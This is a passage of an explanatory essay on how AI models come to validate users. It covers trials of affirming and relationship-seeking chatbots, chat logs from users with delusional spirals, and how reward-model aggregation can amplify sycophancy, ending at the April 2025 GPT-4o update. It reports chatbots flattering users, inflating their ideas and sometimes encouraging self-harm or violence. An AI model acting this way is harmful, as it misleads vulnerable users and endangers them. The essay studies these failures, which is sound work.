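The fall in satisfaction is probably the best evidence so far that affirmation harms wellbeing. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the affirming group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if affirmation had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for asking the AI changed.

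People in the affirming group felt better after their conversations than people in the other two chatbot groups. This didn't lead to a lasting gain, as the groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing. The affirming chatbot also didn't make people think they were better than average. Rathje and colleagues did find that effect after brief conversations, so it may wear off.

Ibrahim and colleagues think affirmation from a chatbot makes people less satisfied with their friends because people compare the two. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group this gap was 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers controlled which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt. People who became unhappy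 with their friends for some other reason might also have started to feel that the chatbot understood them better.

### Liking and wanting

People can keep seeking something after they have mostly stopped enjoying it, so psychologists distinguish liking (enjoying an experience) from wanting (being driven to seek more of it). Suppose the user with the sister asks an assistant every night whether they did the right thing. The first "yes" might bring great relief and the twentieth hardly any, but by then they may find it hard to go to bed without asking.

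In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting separate in this way. They ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the larger, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions again a month later.

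The researchers varied relationship-seeking, which overlaps with validation but isn't the same. A relationship-seeking chatbot uses humor, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows an interest in the person. It might say "I've been thinking about you and your sister all day" without saying that anyone was right. But the two traits tend to come together. When Kirk and colleagues tested their chatbot on a sycophancy benchmark, its score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest (both slightly beyond the range used in the trials). The trials therefore can't show how much of any effect came from agreement.

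To control the dose, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these while the model is running:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each participant, where negative values made the chatbot colder and 0 left it unchanged. Users can't talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner as easily as they could if it came from written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

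Here is how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones over the month, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

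Appeal and attachment rose with the dose of relationship-seeking up to a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the chatbot's displays of emotion excessive. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that approval stopped rising once a chatbot was about as validating as an ordinary assistant. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a λ equivalent of 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already have been closer to the most appealing dose than to any of the other four they tested.

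The appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots also faded. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, while helpfulness ratings were stable. This is a serious problem for preference learning, which usually relies on people's reactions to one reply or one conversation. A reward model trained on first impressions would considerably overestimate how much people enjoy a friendly manner after a month.

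But people came to want the conversations more. Their sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points per week on average, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood. When the study ended, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

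Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Feeling a bit sad at the end of a month-long routine is fairly normal, and the researchers asked only one question about it. So the result shows some attachment but is far from showing addiction.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their own liking and wanting changed over the month:

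| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would be in that group anyway (0.682 × 0.411), which is more than the actual 23%. Many of the 23% may be people whose answers barely changed and happened to drift in opposite directions.

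The comparison between chatbots is better evidence, because chance drift should affect all versions equally. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more ended up wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. If the overall rate is 23%, that is about 25% compared with 21%. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who did neither.

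A month of using relationship-seeking chatbots made no measurable difference to people's answers on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The estimated effects were 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The uncertainty ranges rule out effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot (by 2.5 points out of 100), but this benefit shrank over the month.

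More surprisingly, people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics were slightly better off and those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, so the gap doesn't mean that the personal conversations hurt people. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the main downside of emotional conversations may be that they take time people could have spent on something more useful.

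### Who is harmed

Average effects this small could still hide serious harm to a minority. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such a group and didn't find one. In the three-week trial, the effects on the primary outcomes did not depend on how strong people's social ties were, how agreeable they were or how much they already trusted AI advice. They had registered these tests in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked tests to suit the results. In the shorter experiments, the effects also did not depend on how often people used AI or how close they were to the person they would normally ask.

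These null results are weaker evidence than they sound. The trial had about 340 people in each group, so the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations. When researchers compare the effect in two halves of the sample, such as people with weak and strong social ties, the standard error of the difference is twice as large, or about 0.15. If affirmation had an effect of 0.35 on people with weak ties and 0.05 on everyone else, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. The reported tests also covered only the primary outcomes, which did not include satisfaction with real social interactions.

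Cheng and colleagues likewise found that endorsement affected people similarly regardless of their personality or demographics, with two exceptions. In one experiment, endorsement increased the belief in being right more among people with positive attitudes to AI. In another, it had stronger effects on people who saw the adviser as objective. The causation in the second result could partly run the other way, because people tend to think that someone who agrees with them is being fair.

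*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a trait related to validation matters. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who scored higher on an attachment questionnaire at the start were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their initial loneliness (coefficient 0.11, on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4). People who tended to avoid their own emotions also ended up lonelier (0.07).

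This result could easily mean less than it seems to. Fang and colleagues describe the attachment score as a general tendency to become attached to others, which isn't the same as attachment anxiety. The analysis was also exploratory. The study had no group without a chatbot, so people with high scores might have become lonelier that month anyway, and it didn't vary how validating the chatbot was.

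Heavy users in the same study were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with real people at the end of the month. Again, it is unclear which came first, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let people decide how long to talk. Someone who was already lonely might well talk to a chatbot for longer.

None of these experiments measured excessive reassurance seeking or rejection sensitivity, so the null results don't show that people with these traits are safe. A person with OCD can have plenty of friends, an average level of agreeableness and no particular trust in AI, and still repeatedly ask a chatbot whether they left the stove on.

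### Severe cases

Some people have come to much greater harm than any trial has recorded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, suffered psychological harm. Many came through a support group. All of the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. About half involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved theories that the AI was sentient. One person started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another tried to found a church. One, who believed an AI company was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

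The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they told users that they or their ideas had great significance. One assured a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The overall figure calls for some caution because it includes messages that summarized what the user said to show understanding, which good counselors also do. A language model classified the messages, and it agreed only moderately with human judges.

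The chatbots' responses to people in crisis show why acknowledging a feeling and endorsing an action need separate treatment. After 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged the users' painful feelings about 66% of the time, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help only 56% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm about 10% of the time. After messages about violence towards others, they acknowledged the feelings in about 60% of cases, discouraged violence in 17% and encouraged it in 33%. Moore and colleagues point out that talking about such thoughts can help people, but the chatbots failed by often offering sympathy without resistance and sometimes supporting the plan.

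Cases like these can show that such harm happens and what the conversations look like. For many of the 19 users, interviews or journalists' reporting also back up the logs. But these cases can't show how common the harm is, because the researchers sought out people who had suffered it. They also can't show how much of the harm the chatbots caused, because some of the users might have developed delusions without one, and the study had no logs from similar people who came to no harm. Assistants validated users in 72% of ordinary advice replies on the ELEPHANT benchmark, so frequent validation alone can't distinguish the harmful conversations.

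One plausible mechanism is a spiral of growing confidence. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a simulation in which this happens even to a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic AI. The user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being right and believes the AI is twice as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Each agreement doubles the odds, so the user should be 89% confident after three agreements and 97% confident after five. But if the AI would have agreed regardless, its agreement is no evidence that the idea is right. The simulation shows that a person doesn't need to be gullible or ill to be misled, but it doesn't measure how often real people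 reason like this.

About 81% of the conversations Moore and colleagues studied were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would respond at the same points by replaying 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users. Every model behaved better than the chatbots in the original logs, but all of them still showed some of the harmful behaviors, and newer or larger models weren't consistently better than older or smaller ones. Part of the improvement doesn't reflect better models, because GPT-4o itself did much better in the replay than in the original conversations. This is expected when researchers pick out conversations that went badly and run them again.

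### What people gain

The measured benefits of validating AI are mostly immediate. People feel better after the conversation, feel understood and feel more confident about what to do next. These benefits are real even if they don't last. Someone lying awake after a row with their sister may need to feel better for only a few hours, and being calmer in the morning might make them more willing to call her.

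Validation may be most valuable to people who have nobody else, like several of those Hobbs and colleagues surveyed. A neutral chatbot is a poor comparison for them, since their realistic alternative may be to tell no one. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which AI companions relieved loneliness by being available and making users feel heard. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who depend on them, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

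Chatbots designed for treatment have done better than general-purpose ones. Moore and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and therapy chatbots are designed for purposes other than pleasing the user. The trial suggests that talking to an AI can help, but it provides little evidence about whether endorsement helps.

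Isolated people may also have the most to lose. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower wellbeing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* also cites evidence that heavy, emotionally dependent use can replace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly in people who already lack support. A chatbot might comfort someone every evening while they slowly lose the habit of seeing people. Or they might have been withdrawing already, and the chatbot was the one thing that made it bearable. Correlations can't establish which explanation is right, and the two call for opposite responses from a developer.

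### What nobody has measured

The most common fear about validating AI is that it will damage people's relationships. Researchers have measured intentions to repair a quarrel, expectations about talking to a friend, and satisfaction with other people, but they haven't followed quarrels to see how they ended. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people spent no less time with others after three weeks, but relationships can take much longer to deteriorate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction, which fits the fear. However, prediction over time is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and companionship involves much more than validation.

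Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably argue that small effects could matter a great deal if they last, because so many people use these assistants. But the slightly lower satisfaction seen over three weeks may fade as people get used to the chatbot. The friendly chatbots in the British trials lost much of their appeal within a month, so the chatbots' influence on how people see their friends might fade as well. It might instead build up, as sadness at the end of the week did. A trial would need to run for a year or more to show which happens.

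These results also may not apply to current assistants, which are considerably more capable than the models tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Fang and colleagues also used GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already much smaller than the leading models when they ran their trials in spring 2025. Rathje and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-4o.

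This matters less for the experiments in which researchers controlled how much the chatbot affirmed people, since people probably react similarly to being told they were right whichever model they use. It matters more for estimates of how much affirmation users actually get, which depend on the assistant. A newer model might also give better reasons for what it says. An endorsing reply that drew on details the user mentioned weeks earlier and argued convincingly that the sister was to blame could do more harm than any reply in these experiments, and a warm-candid reply written with the same skill could do more good.

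## Aggregating: one reward model for everyone

Aggregating is the standard method and has practical advantages. The developer needs no information about individual users, has only one assistant to test, and can use raters with no stake in the user's quarrel. But raters disagree, and aggregating has to resolve their disagreements into a single score.

Suppose 100 raters compare the three replies to the user with the sister. Fifty-five rank the endorsing reply first, the warm-candid reply second and the blunt reply last. The other 45 think that blocking her was a mistake, and rank the warm-candid reply first, the blunt reply second and the endorsing reply last. If the three replies are equally common among the candidates, the warm-candid reply gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers the endorsing reply to each of the others.

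### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies in the same order, provided that it has unlimited data and can give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take two replies, A and B. Let P be the share of raters who prefer A, and Q the share that the model predicts, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible, so it maximizes P × log Q + (1 − P) × log(1 − Q).
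2. When A's score rises slightly, this quantity changes at the rate P − Q. So the fit improves if A's score goes up when the model predicts too few wins for A, and down when it predicts too many.
3. A has only one score, which affects its comparisons with every other reply. The best score is the one at which P − Q averages zero over all of A's opponents, weighted by how often each appears. A's predicted average win rate then equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
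4. Every reply faces the same pool of opponents, so a reply's predicted average win rate depends only on its own score, and rises with it. A reply with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 3 in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to AI training with hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes who the rater is and how much they like affirmation.

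Here are the win rates in the example, counting a comparison of a reply with itself as half a win:

| Reply | Against endorsing | Against warm-candid | Against blunt | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Warm-candid | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Blunt | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The warm-candid reply gets the highest score because all 100 raters prefer it to the blunt one. The best-fitting reward scores are about 0.53 for warm-candid, 0 for endorsing and −0.99 for blunt. These scores imply that 63% of raters prefer the warm-candid reply to the endorsing one, but only 45% do. The model has one score per reply and can't fit all three comparisons, so the best overall fit gets this one wrong to match the other two more closely.

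Whether this outcome is good depends on what the compromise is. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies over ones that some people love and others hate, and that critics think it favors bland ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this rule can make an assistant come to feel like "the safe average", even without training for safety. In the example the compromise is candid, but if the candidates had included "Only you can know what's right for your family", perhaps nobody would have objected to that either, and it could have won.

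The result also changes if the developer reduces each comparison to a majority vote before training, a step that looks like routine data cleaning. The reward model then ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, as in the Copeland rule, another old voting rule. The endorsing reply wins both of its contests, so it comes first, and the assistant's advice about the sister is reversed.

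### The pool of candidate replies can decide the winner

The warm-candid reply's victory depends on how often it gets to compete with the blunt one. If blunt replies make up a share b of the pool, the endorsing reply's Borda score minus the warm-candid reply's is

0.05 × (1 − b) − 0.45 × b = 0.05 − 0.5b

So the endorsing reply wins only if blunt replies make up less than 10% of the pool, however the other two replies divide the rest. The winner can change without any rater changing their mind.

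Developers usually generate the candidate replies with a language model, often one that is already warm. The ordinary model that Naveed and Fain tested affirmed users in 78% of its replies to advice questions. If a model like this writes few blunt replies, the raters mostly choose between endorsement and warm candor, and the small majority who prefer endorsement decide the outcome. The same raters would have produced a candid assistant from a more varied pool, but a developer might reasonably conclude that they want endorsement.

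Repeated training could have the same effect. Suppose the three replies start out equally common, and the developer trains the assistant on the scores above with β, the strength of the training, set to 2. The assistant then gives the warm-candid reply 72% of the time, the endorsing reply 25% and the blunt reply 3%. If the developer collects a second round of comparisons on the assistant's own replies, blunt replies fall below the 10% threshold and the endorsing reply scores higher than the warm-candid one. If the developer keeps repeating this process, the two warm replies are about equally common after the fourth round, and the endorsing reply leads by 60% to 40% after the fifth.

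A model may write the same answer in twenty slightly different ways, and Halpern and colleagues describe how these near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated replies. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but someone must then decide what counts as similar. The warm-candid reply resembles the endorsing one in tone and the blunt one in its verdict, so a measure based on style would group the replies differently from one based on advice.

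Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same parameters, so the scores can't be set independently, which the proof doesn't account for. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second. So even the 100 to 0 vote for the warm-candid reply over the blunt one doesn't guarantee it a higher score. This is a theoretical possibility, and it's unclear how often it happens.

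Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 who like endorsement pretend to prefer the blunt reply to the warm-candid one, the Borda scores become 0.53 for endorsing, 0.50 for blunt and 0.47 for warm-candid, so their favorite wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know that a company trains on their feedback might have more.

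### How training magnifies a small majority

Suppose only the two warm replies remain. A vote of 55 to 45 gives the endorsing reply a reward lead of ln(55/45), or 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of the endorsing reply by e^(β × lead). With β at 10, an assistant that starts with even odds endorses about 88% of the time after training, so the reply that 45% of raters wanted appears only 12% of the time.

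The more agreeable reply won about 59% of the untied comparisons in two of the preference datasets described earlier. If people chose those replies only because they were more agreeable, which is doubtful, training this hard would turn even odds of the assistant giving the more agreeable reply into about 97 to 3. A slight preference for agreement in the data could therefore become a strong one in the assistant.

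The change in how often a model agrees also depends on how often it agreed before. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the earlier rate. With the same lead and β at 10, an assistant that endorses such actions 1% of the time would end up endorsing them about 7% of the time, while one that starts at 50% would reach 88%. So preference learning can do less damage if earlier training on example conversations has already made the model reliably candid.

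Training also doesn't always push the assistant towards endorsement when most comparisons favor it. Shapira and colleagues find that when training is gentle, the direction depends on the average reward lead, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters prefer the endorsing reply to nine out of ten candid replies by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth candid reply to the endorsing one by 99 to 1. The endorsing reply wins 54% of comparisons, but its average lead in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so training pushes the assistant towards candor.

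This result is fairly hopeful, since one excellent way of disagreeing can count for more than nine mediocre ones. But when training is strong, a few unusually appealing endorsing replies can also dominate, even if candid replies score higher on average.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote reveals which reply someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

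One might hope that strong feelings would show up as more consistent choices. They do, but only up to a point. Here are two invented populations choosing between the endorsing and warm-candid replies:

| Population | How much people prefer the endorsing reply | Votes for it | Average benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild agreement | Everyone by 0.2 points | 55% | +0.2 |
| Strong minority | 70% by 1.3 points; 30% prefer the other reply by 6 points | 55% | −0.9 |

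In the second population, people in the minority already choose the warm-candid reply 99.8% of the time, so caring twice as much could hardly add any votes. A developer who sees only the 55% can't tell which population produced it, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't help them find out.

According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, under fairly mild assumptions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that recording how long people take to choose can let a developer find the option with the highest average utility, given enough data.

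But response times may be hard to interpret when the replies contain praise. People can like praise at first and doubt it later, so a fast choice of the endorsing reply might mean that the person strongly prefers it, or only that they haven't started to doubt the praise yet.

Measuring how strongly voters feel can't reveal a harm they don't notice. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the affirming chatbot left people feeling better after each conversation but less satisfied with their real social interactions. Someone in that position could honestly vote for the affirming chatbot every day and feel strongly about it.

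If the single standard is endorsement, everybody gets it, including the 45 raters who ranked it last. Present evidence suggests that a very large number of people would probably be slightly less satisfied, and there is an unmeasured risk to those who use reassurance compulsively. If the standard is warm candor, the other 55 lose some immediate pleasure and relief, but probably only briefly, and the reply still acknowledges how people feel. So warm candor looks like the safer choice if a developer has to give everyone the same reply and doesn't know who is asking.

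### How much average satisfaction can be lost?

Even by the users' own standards, a single reward model can do badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means users might get only a quarter of the satisfaction they could have had. Each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1. Users choose between replies according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter, here called η, sets how reliably they pick the one they prefer. With η at 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

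Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 in the worst case. When η is 5, the exact bound is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average for every population. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about η when η is large. When the developer also penalizes the assistant for straying too far from its starting point, as is normal, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with η, and in some set-ups it has no limit.

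They find that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about η/2. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than scoring each reply individually. In the example with 100 raters, the endorsing reply beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so without a penalty for straying, Nash learning would give the endorsing reply every time.

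That could easily be worse for the users than the Borda winner, for instance if the 45 care much more than the 55. Nash learning's good worst-case guarantee doesn't rule this out. Nash learning also uses the same votes as the standard method, so it doesn't correct for harm that voters overlook.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (Haghtalab is an author of both papers), is considerably more favorable to the standard method. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that raters compared and the replies the assistant gave before preference training. If the two match, and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they don't match, it grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of how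 many times more common a reply is in one set than in the other. For example, B is about 3 for a 20-fold mismatch and about 6 for a 400-fold mismatch.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the standard method doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences. This fairly corrects the more alarming reading of the first result. But a guarantee that users get at least some fixed fraction of the best average satisfaction may hold for both the endorsing assistant and the warm-candid one, in which case it doesn't help a developer choose between them.

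The practical advice for avoiding a mismatch is to have raters compare replies from the assistant that developers are about to train. In the example, doing so also removed the blunt replies from the pool, which made endorsement win.

Averages over the whole population can also hide a badly served minority. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to subgroups of users, and they look for one that holds for several groups at once. The developer has to specify the groups in advance. That is fairly easy for age or country, but a developer who wanted to protect people who seek reassurance excessively would first need a way to identify them.

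### Keeping the disagreement visible

Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Raters had more than slight disagreements about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most disagreements came from differences in taste or ambiguous requests, and fewer came from errors. The usual version of the second dataset leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

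Standard reward models favored one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. Zhang and colleagues list ten sources of disagreement, none of them about validation. The most common was length, which played a part in about 40% of the disagreements they examined. These results show that reward models hide disagreement, but they don't measure how often people disagree about being told they are right.

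Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A narrow range suggests that people would mostly agree about the reply, and a wide one suggests that the score depends on something the model can't see. Suppose the 55 raters value the endorsing reply at 3 and the warm-candid reply at 1, while the 45 value them at 0 and 2:

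| Reply | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Average minus spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| Warm-candid | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The endorsing reply has the higher average, but a cautious developer who subtracts the spread from each average would choose the warm-candid one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of caution on jailbreaks, messages designed to trick an assistant into answering harmful requests. Their reward model had learned from some raters judging helpfulness and others judging harmlessness. Penalizing replies on which the two standards conflicted made the model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken reply.

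Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a distribution. These scored 0.16 higher than standard models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes distributional methods useful as a warning system. If the scores for replies to the message about the sister are widely spread, the developer knows that picking one reply will disappoint a lot of people. The spread doesn't show which of those people are right, and it gives no warning about a reply that everybody enjoys but that harms everybody slightly.

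The developer can also pass the disagreement on to the user. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models, one for each cluster of opinion, and then sample from them, write a consensus statement or show several answers. A reply might say that some people would consider the joke unforgivable and others would call the sister today. Such a reply is honest about the disagreement and can help with a moral question. But someone who has felt sick for three weeks may want an actual opinion, and may pick the answer they were hoping for.

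### Does protecting the worst-off group help?

Max-min methods try to protect minorities by choosing the assistant that is best for whichever group it serves worst. In the example above, the endorsing reply is worth 0 to its worst-off group and the warm-candid reply is worth 1, so max-min chooses the warm-candid one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats max-min as a special case of a wider approach, in which the developer maximizes average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

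They calculate each person's welfare from that person's own preferences. This is reasonable for many questions, but it can go badly wrong if some people vote for what harms them. Suppose 10% of users seek reassurance excessively and want endorsement, although it makes them worse off:

| Reply | Value to the other 90%, by their votes | Value to reassurance seekers, by their votes | Reassurance seekers' actual benefit |
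| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Warm-candid | 2 | 0 | +1 |

Averaging the votes gives 1.1 for the endorsing reply and 1.8 for the warm-candid one, so everyone would get the warm-candid reply. Max-min instead compares each reply's lowest group score, which is 1 for the endorsing reply and 0 for the warm-candid one, and so selects the endorsing reply. If the assistant may vary its replies, the max-min solution is to endorse two-thirds of the time. Either way, max-min is meant to protect reassurance seekers but leaves them worse off, and everyone else also gets a reply they like less.

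Max-min would also help a minority who consistently choose against what harms them. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has learned in therapy that reassurance keeps the fear going might reliably choose replies that don't reassure. If most other users liked reassurance, max-min would stop the majority from imposing it on this patient.

Max-min therefore protects people well against harm they recognize but poorly against harm that feels good. It is still unknown which kind of harm applies to most reassurance seekers. A developer could run the same kind of calculation on measurements of later wellbeing instead of votes, but would then be overriding what this group chose.

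### When an AI judge replaces the raters

Developers can also use a language model to score replies against written instructions. This removes the raters' preference for agreement, but the instructions can introduce a new one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with judges that scored replies for different values.

They started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI and deliberately picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then had a larger model write two sets of instructions for each value, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony told the judge to favor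 replies that avoided correcting the user, even when the user had the facts wrong.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each copy on 3,328 messages designed to elicit agreement that the facts or the situation didn't support. Copies whose judge had emphasized the value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for copies whose judge had emphasized its opposite, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A copy with a neutral judge did so 37.89% of the time. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

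The effect was also still growing. The average difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, so longer training might well have produced a larger effect. But the researchers chose the values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they tried 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also used only one small model, so the size of the effect in commercial assistants is unknown.

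This result is useful because the instructions look so ordinary. Few people would object to a supportive assistant, but "supportive" can mean acknowledging that someone feels humiliated or telling them they were right to block their sister. If the instructions don't separate the two, a judge may reward both. Such instructions are also an extreme form of aggregation, because one paragraph that nobody voted on sets the standard for every user. But a developer can read and rewrite that paragraph, which is much harder to do with the tastes of thousands of raters.

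### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of an aggregate standard is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

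OpenAI first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, in passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

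One change was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. A simple formula shows how adding a useful signal can do this:

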